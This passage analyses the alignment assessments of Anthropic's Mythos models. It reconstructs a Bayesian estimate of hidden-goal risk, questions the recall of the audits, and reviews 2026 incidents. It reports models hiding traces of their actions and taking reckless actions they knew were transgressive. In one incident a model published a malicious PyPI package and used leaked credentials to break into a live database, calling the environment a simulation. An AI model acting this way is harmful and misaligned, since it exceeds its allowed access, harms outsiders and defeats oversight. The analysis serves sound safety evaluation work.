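Researchers also used internals to choose which training transcripts to review by hand, selecting those in which features linked to concepts such as deception were most active. In Mythos Preview, this turned up two cases in which the model had cleaned up traces of its actions. Such findings don't require an estimate of the method's reliability, because the transcripts themselves are the evidence. But the method's recall still matters for concluding that there were only two such cases.

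In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If the rate of reckless actions is already known, the finding about internals should not change it, provided that the model will get the same kinds of task. But the finding does affect how well a remedy should be expected to work. Telling a model that an action is harmful should help if it acts recklessly because it doesn't realise this, but may achieve less if it already represents the action as wrong.

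Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had rated Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, as posing "very low" alignment risk. By September the general rating had changed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, and cites an August report covering models up to mid-July. Anthropic found nothing in its tests of Opus 5.5's internals or behaviour that was enough to change the model's risk category.

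### The Mythos Preview assessment as a Bayesian argument

Anthropic gives its ratings in words rather than probabilities, so the numbers below are invented to show how its argument works. The hypothesis is that Mythos Preview has a dangerous goal, pursues it consistently and hides it.

The prior for a hidden misaligned goal comes from evidence about training and earlier models. Anthropic thinks its earlier models were too weak to hide such a goal reliably through heavy use, and none had shown warning signs. A search of the training tasks found none that strongly rewarded seeking power. When researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to the normal training did not readily produce subtle misalignment.

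There were also reasons to raise the prior. The gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of earlier models. The experiments on deliberate misalignment had used a much weaker model. A technical error had also caused 8% of training episodes to reward or penalise the model partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. Suppose all this leaves a prior of 2%.

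| Evidence | Probability if there is no hidden goal | Probability if there is one | Credence in a hidden goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | 2% |
| Behavioural tests reveal no hidden goal | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| Monitored use by staff reveals none | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.67% |
| Inhibiting test recognition has little effect on deception | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45% |

In this version, the internal experiment removes about a third of the remaining probability. That depends on the 0.60 in the last row, the chance that the experiment would miss a hidden goal. If that chance were 0.10, the final credence would be 0.08%, while at 0.90 the experiment would provide no evidence and the credence would stay at 0.67%. Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks direct evidence of the method's reliability, so nobody can say which of these figures is closest to the truth.

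The final credence in the table also depends on the three results being independent, but all three rely on the model being unable to hide a goal well, and Anthropic was only moderately confident that it couldn't. Suppose 40% of models with a hidden goal could hide it from all three methods, the methods' misses were independent for the other 60%, and each method's overall miss rate was the same as in the table. The final credence would then be about 1%, more than double the table's figure.

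Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* similarly supports its claim that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These concern the record of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and the alignment tests. The stronger conclusion therefore depends, as in the table, on the four claims not failing together.

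### Recall before reassurance

A critic can therefore accept the argument's structure and still reject its conclusion until the developer has shown how reliably the assessment detects misalignment in models known to have it.

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods in four exercises, each on a deliberately misaligned model. In the most recent, the model inserted bugs into code, but only after it had used the same external memory file over several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, even though the model had not been trained to conceal it when asked about it in other settings.

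Anthropic replied that this failure is consistent with its claims about its audits, because its staff do not currently use models in the way that would trigger the behaviour. A real model with the same flaw would cause no harm through it until that use changed, for instance because staff adopted a new tool. This is a fair answer for misalignment that appears only in rare conditions. An audit has more chances to catch a model that pursues a bad goal everywhere, but such a model would also have more reason to conceal its goal than the one in the exercise did. Success on simpler test models therefore would not establish how often audits catch models of this kind, which are the most important to catch.

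At a workshop in February 2026, about 25 researchers discussed what would count as a demonstration. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that anyone proposing a deception detector should explain how they know whether a model is lying and what change in the world would make the method stop working. Most also wanted evidence that a detector works on kinds of data it was not trained on. They thought a system card that makes safety claims about a released model should meet a higher standard than a research paper. By that standard, the experiment on Mythos Preview needs a set of models known to behave well only in tests, so that researchers can count how often inhibiting test recognition exposes them. Anthropic cites earlier work that partly supports the method, but acknowledges that nobody has shown that it applies to Anthropic's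 own tests.

A clean result can still be evidence when the method's recall is unknown, so the critic's argument can be pushed too far. An evaluator who considers every recall from 0 to 100% equally likely should expect a recall of 50%. If false alarms are rare, a clean result would then roughly halve a small credence that the problem is present. However, that assumption about recall seems generous for a model that is good at hiding things, and it does not justify reducing the credence by a factor of ten or more.

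### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

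In the system cards, Anthropic correctly identified the kind of behaviour to expect, describing recklessness in Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and biased reasoning in Fable 5. But it underestimated how severe the behaviour could be, and writes that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The comparison is an imperfect test of a forecast, because Anthropic runs security tests of this kind before release, and some of the transcripts may already have existed when it wrote the cards.

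The incidents do not refute the "very low" rating either, because that rating concerned catastrophic harm, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to hide evidence. A hidden goal is therefore not much more probable than before. But the incidents show that the assessments could miss severe misbehaviour of a kind Anthropic already knew about, which should reduce confidence that they would detect kinds it does not know about. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

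Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse, although evaluators mostly worry that it will make the model behave better. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and treated this as permission to attack. When Anthropic later recreated the situation with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it really was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this behaviour implies for real systems, and bad conduct in a test may be ambiguous evidence, as good conduct is.

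Researchers then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had really taken the internet for a simulation. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour outside the original context.** Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.
- **Activations.** Where the model described its environment as simulated, representations of words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text. A tool that translates activations into English, of the type Denamganaï studied, indicated that the environment was real in 44 of 234 actions where the model had called it simulated.
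- **Edited transcripts.** Just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of reality raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.

Anthropic regards the internal evidence as only weakly suggestive. Calculating a likelihood ratio from the 44 cases would require knowing how often the tool produces the same message when a model has no doubts. The tool sometimes described the model as "building a justification" for continuing, but the model was writing out an argument at the time, so this may only be an accurate description of the text. The edited transcripts were more useful for prediction because they showed directly what would and would not change the model's actions. When told plainly that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original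 route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

This partly supports the finding in the Mythos 5 card that the model took reckless actions while aware that they were transgressive. As that finding would suggest, hints of real harm had little effect. But the plain statement worked, so the model's interpretation of its situation made some difference. In July, Anthropic assumed that the model believed what it wrote about the simulation, and it now thinks the claim it based on that assumption was too strong. New monitors that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Both mistakes are reasons to want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

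Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the newest model has the best scores to date on the company's main behavioural audit. These scores are good evidence about the failures the tests now cover, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of yet.

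Outsiders have so far had little opportunity to check these judgements. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before release for its ability to speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment. METR staff also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but worked only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A separate agreement gives METR much wider access, including to transcripts and staff, to investigate the four incidents.

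### Evidence that informs a decision and evidence that settles it

Konrad and colleagues accept the open-box principle, that knowing how a system produces its outputs is relevant to whether and how people should use it. They call it the open-box fallacy to treat such knowledge as the decisive condition for release. Someone would commit this fallacy by concluding, because internal evidence is this uncertain, that nobody should release a powerful model until researchers can explain how it works.

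Suppose a developer using the reconstructed assessment will release the model only if the credence in a hidden goal is below 0.5%. The internal experiment lowered that credence from 0.67% to 0.45%, which was enough to allow the release. Without the behavioural tests and the monitored use, the same experiment would have lowered the credence only from the prior of 2% to about 1.3%, and the developer would not have released the model.

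Konrad and colleagues argue that people don't need an explanation of a system's internals where they can check its outputs independently. They also argue that such an explanation is not enough where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of results and the power to stop someone practising. Konrad and colleagues would authorise an AI system for one use at a time and require a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. If any were missing, strength in the others could not make up for it.

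The best argument for inspecting a model's internals is that they may be the only place to find evidence of concealed goals. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of such goals, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they deny that it should be required in every case, citing a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between hazard detection in a model's internals and the model's output behaviour.

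That study suggests that finding a problem inside a model may not be enough to correct it. This does not answer the objection, because a developer who finds a deceptive goal can choose not to release the model. A better answer is that no current method has been shown to find most such goals, so a search that finds none can't rule them out either.

The comparison with surgeons is also least convincing here. Monitoring and withdrawal work well when harm shows up early and people can limit it, but a model that acts harmfully only when a rare opportunity arises might give no warning. Developers can still reduce that risk without knowing the model's goals. Anthropic's assessments separate the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the risk depends on their product. Better security that halves the chance of success therefore lowers the estimated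 risk as much as evidence that halves the estimated chance of an attempt, and the security may be easier to test.
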